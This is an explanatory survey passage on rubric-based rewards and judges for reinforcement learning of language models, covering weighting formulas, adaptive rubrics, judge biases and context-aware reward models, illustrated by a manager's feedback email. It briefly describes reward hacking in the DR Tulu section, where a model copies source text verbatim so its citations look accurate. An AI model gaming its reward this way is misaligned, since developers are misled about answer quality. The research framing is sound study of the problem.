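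Other researchers keep the weight of a fault negative and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights. The gentle draft then scores 0.7 and the blunt one (8 − 4)/10, or 0.4. This doesn't change which draft scores higher, nor does it change training, since GRPO rescales the scores within each group. The formula can matter when developers also round negative totals up to zero, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). A draft with none of the desired features then scores 0 whether or not it has the fault. Under any of these formulas, a draft can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

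Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation. They gave the judge the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, and told it to consider all the criteria together and return one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. Developers don't have to choose numerical weights with this method, but because the judge returns only the rating, they can no longer see how it assessed each criterion.

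### Training and results

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for 300 steps. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini scored them against that prompt's rubric, and GRPO used the scores to adjust the model's weights.

Their main baseline was direct Likert-scale judging, in which the same judge rates each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The judge's instructions were otherwise almost the same as for implicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation, the best rubric method, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

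The HealthBench gain may come partly from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed right answers, but the gain there is smaller.

In another experiment, the researchers compared the physicians' rubrics with generated ones, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

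| What the training used | Score on held-out HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics generated without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics generated from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics alone raised the score by about 8 points over plain ratings. But giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric did almost as well, so much of the benefit may come from any standard specific to the question. Breaking the reference answer into criteria added another 4.2 points. These results support the view that rubrics preserve the situation, with good evidence that specific standards help and weaker evidence that the standards need to be lists.

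Gunjal and colleagues also trained against four generic criteria that applied to every prompt: the response is correct, answers the whole question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. These worked less well than prompt-specific rubrics, and they attribute the difference to requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria miss. This could happen with the manager's two drafts, which are both correct, complete and concise. A judge could tell them apart only by the fourth criterion, and it would have to work out the manager's practical needs from the conversation.

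The weights in the formula did not improve the score, which rose from 37.2% to 38.8% when the researchers removed the labels marking criteria as essential, important or optional. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, perhaps because it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes another model will make. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the less important criteria helped.

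The claim that rubrics make judging more consistent has mixed support. The researchers gave judges of different sizes pairs of answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. Each pair had an answer approved by a clinician and a deliberately worsened version of it. Rubrics helped every judge pick the better answer, and helped small judges most. The researchers then trained models using four different judges. These models scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics and between 22.0% and 25.4% without. Rubrics raised the score by 4.7 points for the model trained with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.1 for the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

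### Rubrics that change during training

Critics object that a rubric written before training becomes outdated as the model changes. The model may eventually meet every criterion or develop faults that the rubric's author did not foresee. GRPO can learn nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same rubric score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that in 95.5% of such groups every response scored 0.8 or more, while in only 2.2% did every response score 0.2 or less.

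Such ties are harmless if the rubric is complete. If every draft names the errors, suggests a date, welcomes the colleague back and asks whether the date is manageable, there may be nothing left to teach. But if the rubric leaves something out, tied drafts may still differ in ways that matter, and no criterion rewards the better one. Several groups have therefore tried updating the rubric as the model learns.

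Rezaei and colleagues find new criteria by comparing responses. In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds the true but irrelevant fact that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid.

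At each step of the method, the current model and a comparison model answer the same prompt. The comparison model is either the model before training or a copy from the previous step. Another language model, o3-mini, looks at eight pairs of responses and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. It is instructed not to write criteria that have no basis in either response, and to distinguish helpful responses from those that game the system. The judge then scores the responses on the old and new criteria together.

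The researchers also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true value of a response is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. They then prove that

size of the error in the training update ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G depends on how sensitive the trained model's outputs are to changes in its own weights. In the manager's case, leaving out the two criteria about the colleague's situation leaves out 6 of the 14 points. Adding them would lower the limit on the error, although the proof gives no assurance that a language model comparing drafts would find them.

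Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using human-written rubrics, then tested a method that adds new criteria to them. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone, and to 55.0% with the better version of the method. Adding the same fixed criteria to every prompt gave 44.4%, below the human-written rubrics alone, which supports writing criteria for each prompt. However, longer answers explain much of the improvement. After correcting for length, the win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% with the human-written rubrics, and at most 31.5% with the new criteria.

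*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to "deep research", in which a model searches many times and writes a long answer with citations. A language model first writes a rubric for each question from web search results. During training, the same language model reads the responses and search results of the model being trained, and proposes further criteria. Some reward useful information in a response, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. Such copying is reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer.

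To keep the list short, the researchers drop new criteria on which all the responses score the same, rank the others by the spread of their scores, and keep those with the widest spread. This removes criteria that currently give the model nothing to learn from, but it could also remove a criterion that no response meets yet. If none of the manager's drafts mentioned the leave, a new criterion about it would have no spread and be dropped. A later draft that did mention the leave would then get no credit for it unless the criterion was proposed again.

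The finished model averaged 65.6 on four research benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Using only the initial rubrics, without the new criteria, lowered scores by up to 2 points, so most of the gain did not depend on updating the rubrics. A shorter experiment, which started from an average of 54.7, compared kinds of fixed rubric. A single general rubric gave 54.8, rubrics written for each question without searching gave 55.6, and rubrics based on a search gave 56.7. Nearly all of this improvement came from one benchmark on scientific literature. On the other three, scores with the search-based rubrics stayed within two points of their starting values.

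### Learning to write rubrics

A language model can also be trained to write better rubrics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, present Rubric-ARM, which trains a rubric writer and a judge from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone. The judge then reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, explains how each response does on each criterion, and picks a winner.

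Nobody has to label good rubrics, because a rubric counts as good if it helps this particular judge pick the response that people preferred. The researchers first hold the writer fixed and reward the judge for picking that response. They then hold the judge fixed and reward the writer when its rubric leads the judge to that response, and they keep alternating between the two. When they trained the writer first instead, the average score across their tests fell from 74.8 to 72.4, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer misleading feedback.

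One test case shows how a good rubric can help a judge keep the context. The prompt describes war and its suffering, then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One response is about armed conflict, and the other explains that a thumb war is a harmless game. Without a rubric, one reasoning judge chose the response about armed conflict and another chose neither. Rubric-ARM's rubric writer started with a hard rule that the response must address whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge chose correctly.

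Writing a rubric was not enough without training. The original model averaged 58.9 when the researchers only prompted it to write rubrics and judge with them, compared with 74.8 after training. On PPE's instruction-following questions, where the generative model of Lee and colleagues had scored close to chance, training raised the score from 53.8 to 70.8. A reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters, four times as many as each of Rubric-ARM's two models, averaged 74.0.

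Rubric-ARM learns from preference labels, so labels pooled from the two workplaces would mislead its rubric writer as they mislead a scalar model. But a manager could at least read the rubric and correct it.

### Adjusting the weights

Tyagi and colleagues keep the criteria and change how much each one counts during training. In GRPO, a criterion that every response meets cancels out, just as a prompt term does, and a criterion that no response meets adds nothing to any score. The researchers took two models that had not yet trained on the rubrics and graded their responses to 1,300 prompts. Depending on the model and dataset, 17 to 26% of the criteria were met by every response, and another 20 to 33% were met by none. About half of the criteria with the highest weights also failed to separate the responses.

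Their method, POW3R, multiplies each human-assigned weight by a factor that rises with how much the judge's verdicts on that criterion vary. Suppose one category of the manager's rubric contains "names both errors", with weight 5, and "gives a date", with weight 3. Every draft names both errors, and half give a date. If the factors are 0.5 and 1.5, the weights become 2.5 and 4.5, and the date's share of the category rises from 38% to 64%. Each category keeps its share of the total reward, and the researchers still use the original weights to evaluate the trained model.

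GRPO already does part of this by rescaling the differences that remain between drafts. In a rubric with only one category, lowering the weight of criteria that don't separate the drafts would therefore change nothing. POW3R makes a difference when it changes the balance among criteria that do separate the drafts. In the example, the date would count for more relative to criteria in other categories, such as care for the colleague.

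Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R beat other ways of combining the criteria in 24 of 30 comparisons, and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. The improvement in final quality may be small. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a later method that beat unadjusted weights by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R's own gain over unadjusted weights was about 0.9 points in those experiments.

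POW3R also sets a minimum for each factor, so a criterion never loses all its weight. If no draft in the first hundred training steps mentions the colleague's leave, a later draft that mentions it still earns credit.

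## The case that the loss moves into the rubric and the judge

With a prompt-specific rubric, an author reduces a situation to a short list of criteria, a judge checks each draft against them, and a formula combines the judge's answers into one number. A sceptic can accept that rubrics have produced good results and still argue that each step discards some of what made a draft right.

### One draft, four steps

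Suppose the assistant writes a new draft for the manager. In it, the manager names both errors outright, acknowledges how hard the past month has been, and lets the colleague choose a date for the corrected version. People who know the manager and the colleague would call it good feedback.

Context can first be lost when the rubric's author writes the criteria. An author who has read about the leave might write "acknowledges the bereavement" without knowing that this colleague hates seeing private matters in work emails. The criteria can also miss why a stated fact matters. Gunjal and colleagues wanted criteria that a reader without expertise could check, and it is easier to check for a greeting than for tact. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes criteria as typically underspecified because they define what to evaluate but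 not how. For broad qualities such as helpfulness, it cites agreement with human consensus of only 0.3 to 0.4 (Kendall's τ), even when the rubric describes each level of performance.

Qualities that are easy to check can then dominate the total. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), essays by language models got higher totals than students' essays on a Korean writing rubric, helped by formal features on which ratings clustered near the maximum. But the students had the highest or joint-highest averages on natural phrasing and both creativity criteria. Readers agreed only weakly on those three criteria, so the students' advantage there is uncertain.

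Next, the judge reads the draft. If its input contains the criteria and the draft but not the earlier turn, it may take "how hard the past month has been" as a remark about workload. Even if the input includes the whole conversation, the draft's length or polish may influence the score.

The judge then has to answer yes or no. A kind sentence written for this colleague and a bare "Welcome back" both count as a welcome. Graded scores keep the difference but can distort the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between a judge's scores for meeting and missing a criterion may be larger for some criteria than for others. Suppose drafts that name the errors get 9 out of 10 for accuracy and the others get 2, while considerate drafts get 7 for care and the others get 5. With equal weights, naming the errors adds 7 points and being considerate adds only 2,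 although the rubric's author wanted them to count the same.

Finally, the formula adds the answers up, so a draft can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a draft welcomes the colleague back, suggests a date and asks whether it is manageable, but names neither error. Under the earlier four-criterion rubric, this draft scores 9/14, or 0.64, which is higher than the blunt draft's 0.57 even though it contains no feedback.

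### Two features that no weights can combine

Better weights would fix that last example, but in other cases no weights work. Consider two features of a draft: whether it criticises plainly, and whether it mentions the bereavement. Suppose that people who know the colleague would give these scores:

| Draft | Plain criticism (C) | Mention (M) | Desired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the errors and acknowledges the loss | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
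| Only hints that some figures need another look | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Offers condolences, then the same hint | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| States the errors and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |

The condolences make the hint worse because the colleague may conclude that the manager thinks they are too fragile for criticism. When the manager criticizes plainly, the same condolences show that the manager has remembered what happened.

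A weighted sum has the form

score = b + w_C × C + w_M × M

where b is a constant. The hint alone must beat the hint with condolences, so b > b + w_M, which means that w_M is negative. The draft with both features must beat the one with criticism alone, so b + w_C + w_M > b + w_C, which means that w_M is positive. No number is both, so no choice of weights gives the desired ranking. Rescaling the total or subtracting a group average doesn't help, because neither changes the order.

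A developer who fits the weights to the desired scores by least squares gets 0.3 + 0.4 × M, with a weight of exactly zero on plain criticism. The draft that offers condolences and hints at the problem scores 0.7, the same as the best draft, so training would reward any mention of the death, whether or not the colleague learns what is wrong.

The proof concerns features that interact within a response. A prompt-specific rubric can handle some features whose value depends on the situation. The proof also doesn't show how often one feature reverses the effect of another. When each feature helps or harms regardless of the others, a sum can rank the drafts correctly.

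### Compound criteria and other repairs

The author can express the interaction as one compound criterion: "The draft either criticises plainly and mentions the bereavement, or does neither." With a weight of 0.6 for this criterion and 0.4 for mentioning the bereavement, the four drafts score exactly 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0. So a list of yes-or-no criteria can capture the case, as long as somebody thinks of the right criterion.

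However, the judge's task becomes harder because it has to make two judgements and combine them correctly. If it gets each feature right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the compound right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct judgements, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two errors that cancel). A developer could have the judge answer two simple questions and let a program combine the answers. The error rate would be the same, but the developer could see which answer was wrong. The model being trained may also learn to exploit the judge's errors on compound criteria.

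Several researchers have changed how criterion scores are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Grouping the two features would reward the best draft but leave the other three tied. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If naming the errors is essential, the reward for the friendly draft without feedback falls from 0.64 to zero. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of how a prompt's criteria depend on one another and uses it to revise the judge's scores before adding them.

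These repairs work only if the author or the system has identified the right dependencies. A rubric with 7 criteria has 21 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190. Implicit aggregation removes the need to list the dependencies, but it also hides how the judge combines the criteria.

### The same dispute in education

Educational researchers have argued over preset criteria for decades. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of marking essays and other open-ended work. In analytic grading, a marker scores fixed criteria and usually combines the scores by a rule. In holistic grading, the marker judges the work as a whole and gives reasons afterwards. Sadler calls analytic grading indeterminate, meaning that its criteria and rule cannot always produce the right grade, even if the criteria are clearly worded.

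One reason is that any list of criteria leaves some out. Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists without exhausting them. A marker may therefore find that the decisive quality of an essay is not on the list. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion, and the marker cannot use it without breaking the promise to grade only on the published criteria. Lists also leave out qualities that markers cannot put into words.

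Sadler also disputes that criteria stay separate. Markers often find that the first few criteria leave little for the rest to measure. By contrast, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* includes division into "mutually independent units" in its definition of a rubric.

Sadler suggests a stringent test for a set of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding work that falls short on any criterion, or a poor one that does well on all of them. Developers could apply this test to a rubric before training. The manager's four criteria would fail it, because a draft could meet all four and still blame the errors on the colleague's grief.

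Sadler's evidence is mostly conversations with academics, and he does not measure how often the problems occur. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, observed marking more directly by asking 12 lecturers to think aloud as they graded two assignments. The lecturers judged holistically. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did used them mostly afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade. This shows how people mark, but not that their holistic grades are more accurate.

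Sadler concedes that holistic marking has faults, including bias about race and gender, drifting standards and the influence of the previous essay. He also acknowledges research in other fields in which formulas matched or outperformed experts, sometimes performing nearly as well with equal or even random weights. He doubts that this transfers to essays, which have no later outcome to check the formula against. Gunjal and colleagues' results give formulas some support, since removing the importance labels did not hurt their trained model.

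Unlike Sadler's markers, developers are not bound by the criteria they started with, so they can also add an emergent criterion halfway through training, as Rezaei and colleagues do. This helps with qualities that somebody notices and can describe.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) names two ways an assessment can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment is too narrow and omits important parts of what it should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than what it should measure affects the scores, such as heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge. Messick holds that both threaten every assessment. He also wants the scoring rule to match how the parts combine in reality. In his example of placing students in mathematics courses, a total score lets strength in some algebra skills hide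 weakness in others, so minimum requirements for each skill might place students better.

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that rubrics for creative writing leave out part of the quality they are meant to measure, a flaw called construct underrepresentation. They say that character, plot logic, tone and theme constrain one another, so a weighted sum omits what arises from their combination. Their team first built an annotation scheme with six top-level dimensions, each split into two or three parts and some split again. Annotators could tell that a paragraph failed as a whole but could not attribute the failure to any one part of the scheme. Zou and Xu blame the requirement to report every dimension separately, and say that cutting the scheme to three dimensions would not solve the problem.

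Contrary to their claim, weighted sums do not assume that the dimensions are conditionally independent. Qualities that tend to occur together can still add up correctly, and independent ones can interact. The proof about the manager's drafts requires only that the qualities interact.

Their experiment adds little support to the argument. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 100 examples of expert reasoning and report that it became better at telling good literary choices from bad ones (p = 0.041 on 20 pairs). But they chose that version from seven checkpoints partly by its p-value, and they did not compare it with a model trained using a rubric.

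### Biases that judges add

Even with a perfect rubric, a judge can also introduce construct-irrelevant variance. Shan and Shao note that rewards correlated with length or style can favour wordy, well-formatted answers whose content is no better. Suppose a judge would put the gentle draft 1 point ahead on substance after a bereavement and 1 point behind otherwise. If the judge also adds 1.5 points because the gentle draft is longer, that draft leads by 2.5 points after a bereavement and by 0.5 otherwise. The judge now prefers it in both situations, which is an example of flattening. A test that included only bereaved colleagues would miss the fault, because the bias favours the right draft in those cases.

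A judge comparing two responses may favour one because it comes first or second. Developers can run the comparison in both orders and average the results. If the verdict flips with the order, the average is a tie, which removes the bias but doesn't identify the better response.

Judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which judges favoured their own outputs. During training, this bias could reward a model for sounding like the judge, whether or not its answer fits the manager's workplace.

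A confident tone can mislead a judge that cannot check the claim. In the report, the sales total disagrees with the appendix, and either figure could be wrong. Calling the total wrong may make a draft sound more authoritative than asking the colleague to check both figures, although asking is more accurate.

Narrow criteria leave less room for these biases, because judging whether a draft names both errors depends less on taste than judging whether the draft is good. But Sadler sees little reason to think that smaller judgements are free of the biases that affect larger ones. Judges may also resist a rubric whose standards differ from their own.

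### Do verdicts follow the criteria?

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto to test how closely judges' verdicts follow their criteria. The benchmark consists of 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The judge compared each response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count for the task and gave an overall verdict.

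The researchers converted these judgements to scores from 1 to 5 and tried to predict the overall score from the other five:

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of pairs, which can represent interactions like the one between plain criticism and mentioning the bereavement. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts was left unexplained by whichever version fitted better.

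| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Reasoning brought verdicts closer to the criteria, which gives some support to judges that reason in words. The squares and products explained only about 2 to 4 percentage points more than the plain sum, so consistent interactions between pairs of criteria account for little of the gap.

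The judges' scores on different criteria were hard to tell apart. In one setting, the rank correlations averaged over the four judges were above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. A more complete response is often less concise, so a judge that distinguished completeness from conciseness should sometimes score a response high on one and low on the other.

Both results have caveats. The models compared in that setting ranged from a 125-million-parameter model from 2022 to a version of GPT-4, and a very weak model will do badly on most criteria. The judges' instructions also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both.

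The unexplained variance may include good judgement. The instructions told judges to reconsider the weights for each task, but the regression used one set of weights for all tasks. A judge that rightly gave care more weight in feedback to the bereaved than in a coding question would therefore look inconsistent. However, GPT-4o-mini received the same instructions, and its verdicts followed the criteria much more closely. The researchers also failed to extract about 13 to 17% of the scores from DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, and counted them as ties. All four judges are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

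The two results matter for different kinds of rubric reward. When the judge gives one overall rating, that rating may depart from the rubric. Adding up separate verdicts with a formula prevents this, but if the verdicts are correlated, the total may count one general impression several times.

Aggregation can also hide such problems. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings for whole models using the benchmark's usual method, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Someone who saw only the final rankings would have no reason to suspect that individual verdicts had strayed from the criteria.

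### Losses that people can find

Defenders of rubrics can accept much of this and reply that people can repair a loss they can see. Suppose drafts with condolences and vague hints start to win. A developer who has kept the judge's answers can check which criteria earned the points. The developer can then see that no criterion connects the condolences with plain criticism, and add a compound criterion that the judge can use the same day.

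With a scalar reward model, the developer would have to guess the cause, test that guess with drafts that differ in one feature, collect new labels and retrain the model. Retraining can itself do damage, as Mao and colleagues found with their length instructions.

This reply is strongest for losses in the criteria and the formula. Even there, someone who doesn't know that the colleague wants privacy won't notice anything wrong with "acknowledges the bereavement", and few developers will read tens of thousands of criteria closely. A judge's biases don't appear in the rubric, but separate answers on each criterion make some of its faults measurable. Feuer and colleagues could compare judges' verdicts with their answers on the criteria only because the judges had recorded both.

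## The case that the context supplied matters more than the form of the scorer

If the context given to a judge leaves out that the colleague hates seeing private matters in work emails, the judge will probably reward a draft that mentions the bereavement, whether it reasons for three paragraphs first or returns only a number. People who think context matters more than form believe most flattening starts with missing context like this.

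Part of their case is a matter of logic, since no scorer can use a fact that its input leaves out. In the earlier example of the two workplaces, a scorer given only the conversation can match at most 55% of the annotators' choices, however good its reasoning or long its rubric. A scorer also given the workplace can match 85%.

The rest of the case, which needs evidence, is that even a scalar reward model will rank the drafts correctly if the input contains the right context and training has included cases in which that context reverses the verdict.

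### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues developed this view into a method called context-aware preference modelling. They start from the economist Amartya Sen's definition of a "basic" value judgement, one that is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators make are non-basic, because some further fact could reverse them. An annotator who picks the gentle draft has silently guessed what the manager needs and judged the drafts against that guess. The researchers propose separating these steps by first choosing a context and then judging within it.

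They prove a limit on the error that results. Let Δ(c) be the number of points by which the blunt draft should lead the gentle one in the real context c. Let Δ̂(c) be the lead that the reward model would predict if it knew c, and Δ̂(ĉ) the lead it predicts in the context ĉ that it assumes. Then

error in the predicted lead ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error in judging, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. Suppose the blunt draft should trail by 1.4 points at the manager's workplace, and the reward model predicts that it trails by 1.0 there and leads by 2.0 at the other workplace. The model's error is 0.4 points if it assumes the right workplace and 3.4 if it assumes the wrong one. Even a perfect judge of drafts at the manager's workplace would be off by 3.4 points if it assumed the manager worked at the other one and predicted a lead of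 2.0.

Splitting the problem into finding the context and judging the responses doesn't necessarily make it easier. If the context were "the preferred response is the gentle draft", nothing would be left to judge, and all the difficulty would be in finding the context. Pitis and colleagues expect the split to help when one short context, such as a description of the user, settles many comparisons.

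### Comparisons that the context reverses

Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) is a dataset of more than 20,000 comparisons built to test whether reward models can judge within a context. Each pair of responses comes with two contexts that favour opposite responses. For example, one prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, which suits a student writing for a nutrition class. The other covers sales and profits, which suits a student entering a business competition. A reward model that ignores the context will be right half the time, however well it judges essays in general.

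The context is either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion states directly what matters, such as verified nutritional facts, while a scenario describes the person's circumstances and the scorer has to work out what they imply. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the dataset. In a small blind check, people agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% of those for scenarios.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral RM, a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, on RPR and UltraFeedback. They call the result a context-aware reward model, or CARM. The table shows how often each model chose the right response. The last column gives results on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset that CARM did not train on. In that dataset, the context is a standing instruction to the assistant.

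| Model | Kind | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | Scalar | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM 7B | Scalar | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral CARM 7B | Scalar, trained on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | General model as judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
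| GPT-4 Turbo | General model as judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The two ordinary scalar models gained about as much from the context as GPT-4 Turbo did. Both kinds of model scored 10 to 15 points lower with scenarios than with criteria. The manager's conversation resembles a scenario because it mentions the leave but not what the leave implies for feedback. Training on reversals almost removed the gap between scenarios and criteria for CARM. CARM's lead on RPR comes partly from training on the same kind of data, but its ten-point lead on Multifaceted Bench is harder to explain that way.

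The small models did less well on a harsher test. The researchers added an instruction to ordinary comparisons saying that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would agree with the original labels much less than half the time. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Mistral RM still agreed with 64.8% of the labels and CARM with 51.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39.3% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 35.2%. The last two models are generative but also far larger, so the result could reflect size as much as form.

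Pitis and colleagues also tested whether a single context can serve many prompts. They wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test set as each user would. Without a profile, CARM agreed with 52.8% of these labels on average. Agreement rose to 63.7% when GPT-4 Turbo inferred a profile from 2 of the user's choices, and to 76.2% with 32 choices, not far below the 80.3% with the true profile. For one user, though, 32 choices raised agreement only from 53.0% to 60.5%.

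These results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced the general models in the table several times, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current judge would do. The preferences in the data are also synthetic, mostly in English, and concern single requests with no earlier turns. RPR shows that a stated context can decide a comparison, but it was built to have that property, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement among real annotators comes from missing context.

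### Stating the principle

Later researchers also added context to the input, but of a different kind. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a principle, a written statement of what should count as good. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model reads the principle, the prompt and a list of responses, reasons in words, and then scores and ranks the whole list. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench, so the benchmark tests the model on principles that were not used in training.

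To find the right ranking under each principle, they combined the verdicts of four large language models and kept only the rankings that two human annotators both accepted. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, close to the 82.5% of GPT-4.1, a much more general OpenAI model. Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything was built on, scored 71.3%, and three scalar models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%.

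None of the scalar models had trained with principles, so the comparison doesn't show whether the generative models' advantage came from their form or their training. Removing parts of RewardAnything is more informative. Accuracy fell to 67.4% when the researchers took the principles out of both training and testing, and to 73.9% when they kept the principles but stopped the model from reasoning before it gave scores. Both mattered, but the principles mattered more. Each drop may exaggerate the importance of what was removed, though. A model that learned to reason first may do unusually badly when it can't, and a model that never sees the principle is bound to lose accuracy on a benchmark whose right answers depend on it.

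RewardAnything scored 86.4 on RM-Bench when given a principle that ranked factual accuracy above style and length. But the 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork-Reward-V2 later scored higher. Developers can build a standard into the weights if it is the same for every prompt. Stating the standard in the input is most useful when it varies, for example between a company that wants plain criticism and one that doesn't.

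Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B using a single principle, which was to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones gently, offering an alternative. The training used 2,000 prompts and no preference labels. The resulting model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than a version trained against a leading scalar reward model, and it made more of its necessary refusals constructive. The principle specified what the reward model should value but contained no facts about any particular user, so the reward model still had to find those in the conversation.

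### Showing examples of the preference

People often can't put a norm into words but can show which of two drafts they prefer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a scalar-type reward model that takes a few labelled comparisons as input before scoring new responses. Developers can change how it scores by changing the comparisons, without retraining it.

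The scoring layer returns two numbers for each response instead of one. The first, u, works like an ordinary score and replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that A beats B. The second, s, measures how much evidence the model has, and the two responses' values of s determine the model's confidence in that probability. During training, a penalty pulls the model towards uncertainty and shrinks as the number of examples grows, so a single example shouldn't make the model certain. At the setting the researchers chose, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of about 92% after one example and 99% after eight.

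The model scored 60.5 on RM-Bench with one example and 70.8 with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2 and a small general model used as a judge scored 70.3, so the examples gave it no real advantage over them in general quality. The examples were more useful for changing which responses the model preferred. When the researchers reversed the labels in safety and honesty datasets, so that the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, the model followed the reversed preference with up to 89% accuracy. Ordinary scalar models cannot follow such a change because their preferences are fixed after training, and the ones tested did no better on RM-Bench when given the same examples.

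The same flexibility is also a risk. A reward model that can learn a workplace's norms from a handful of examples can also learn, in the same way, the preferences of someone who wants help with fraud. The method does not distinguish legitimate differences of taste from harmful preferences, so developers have to control who supplies the examples.

Hong and colleagues also mixed normal and reversed examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference as often as it appeared in the examples. With 64 examples, the model was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, less than the judge. Matching the proportion is useful for representing a divided population. It doesn't help a manager whose workplace has one clear norm if the examples reflect two, because the model would reproduce the division.

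More recent work suggests that reward models often miss the preference shown in a user's examples. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personalised reward models that read a user's past comparisons in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. The models still gave the same verdict in 85.95% of the cases they had judged correctly before the swap.

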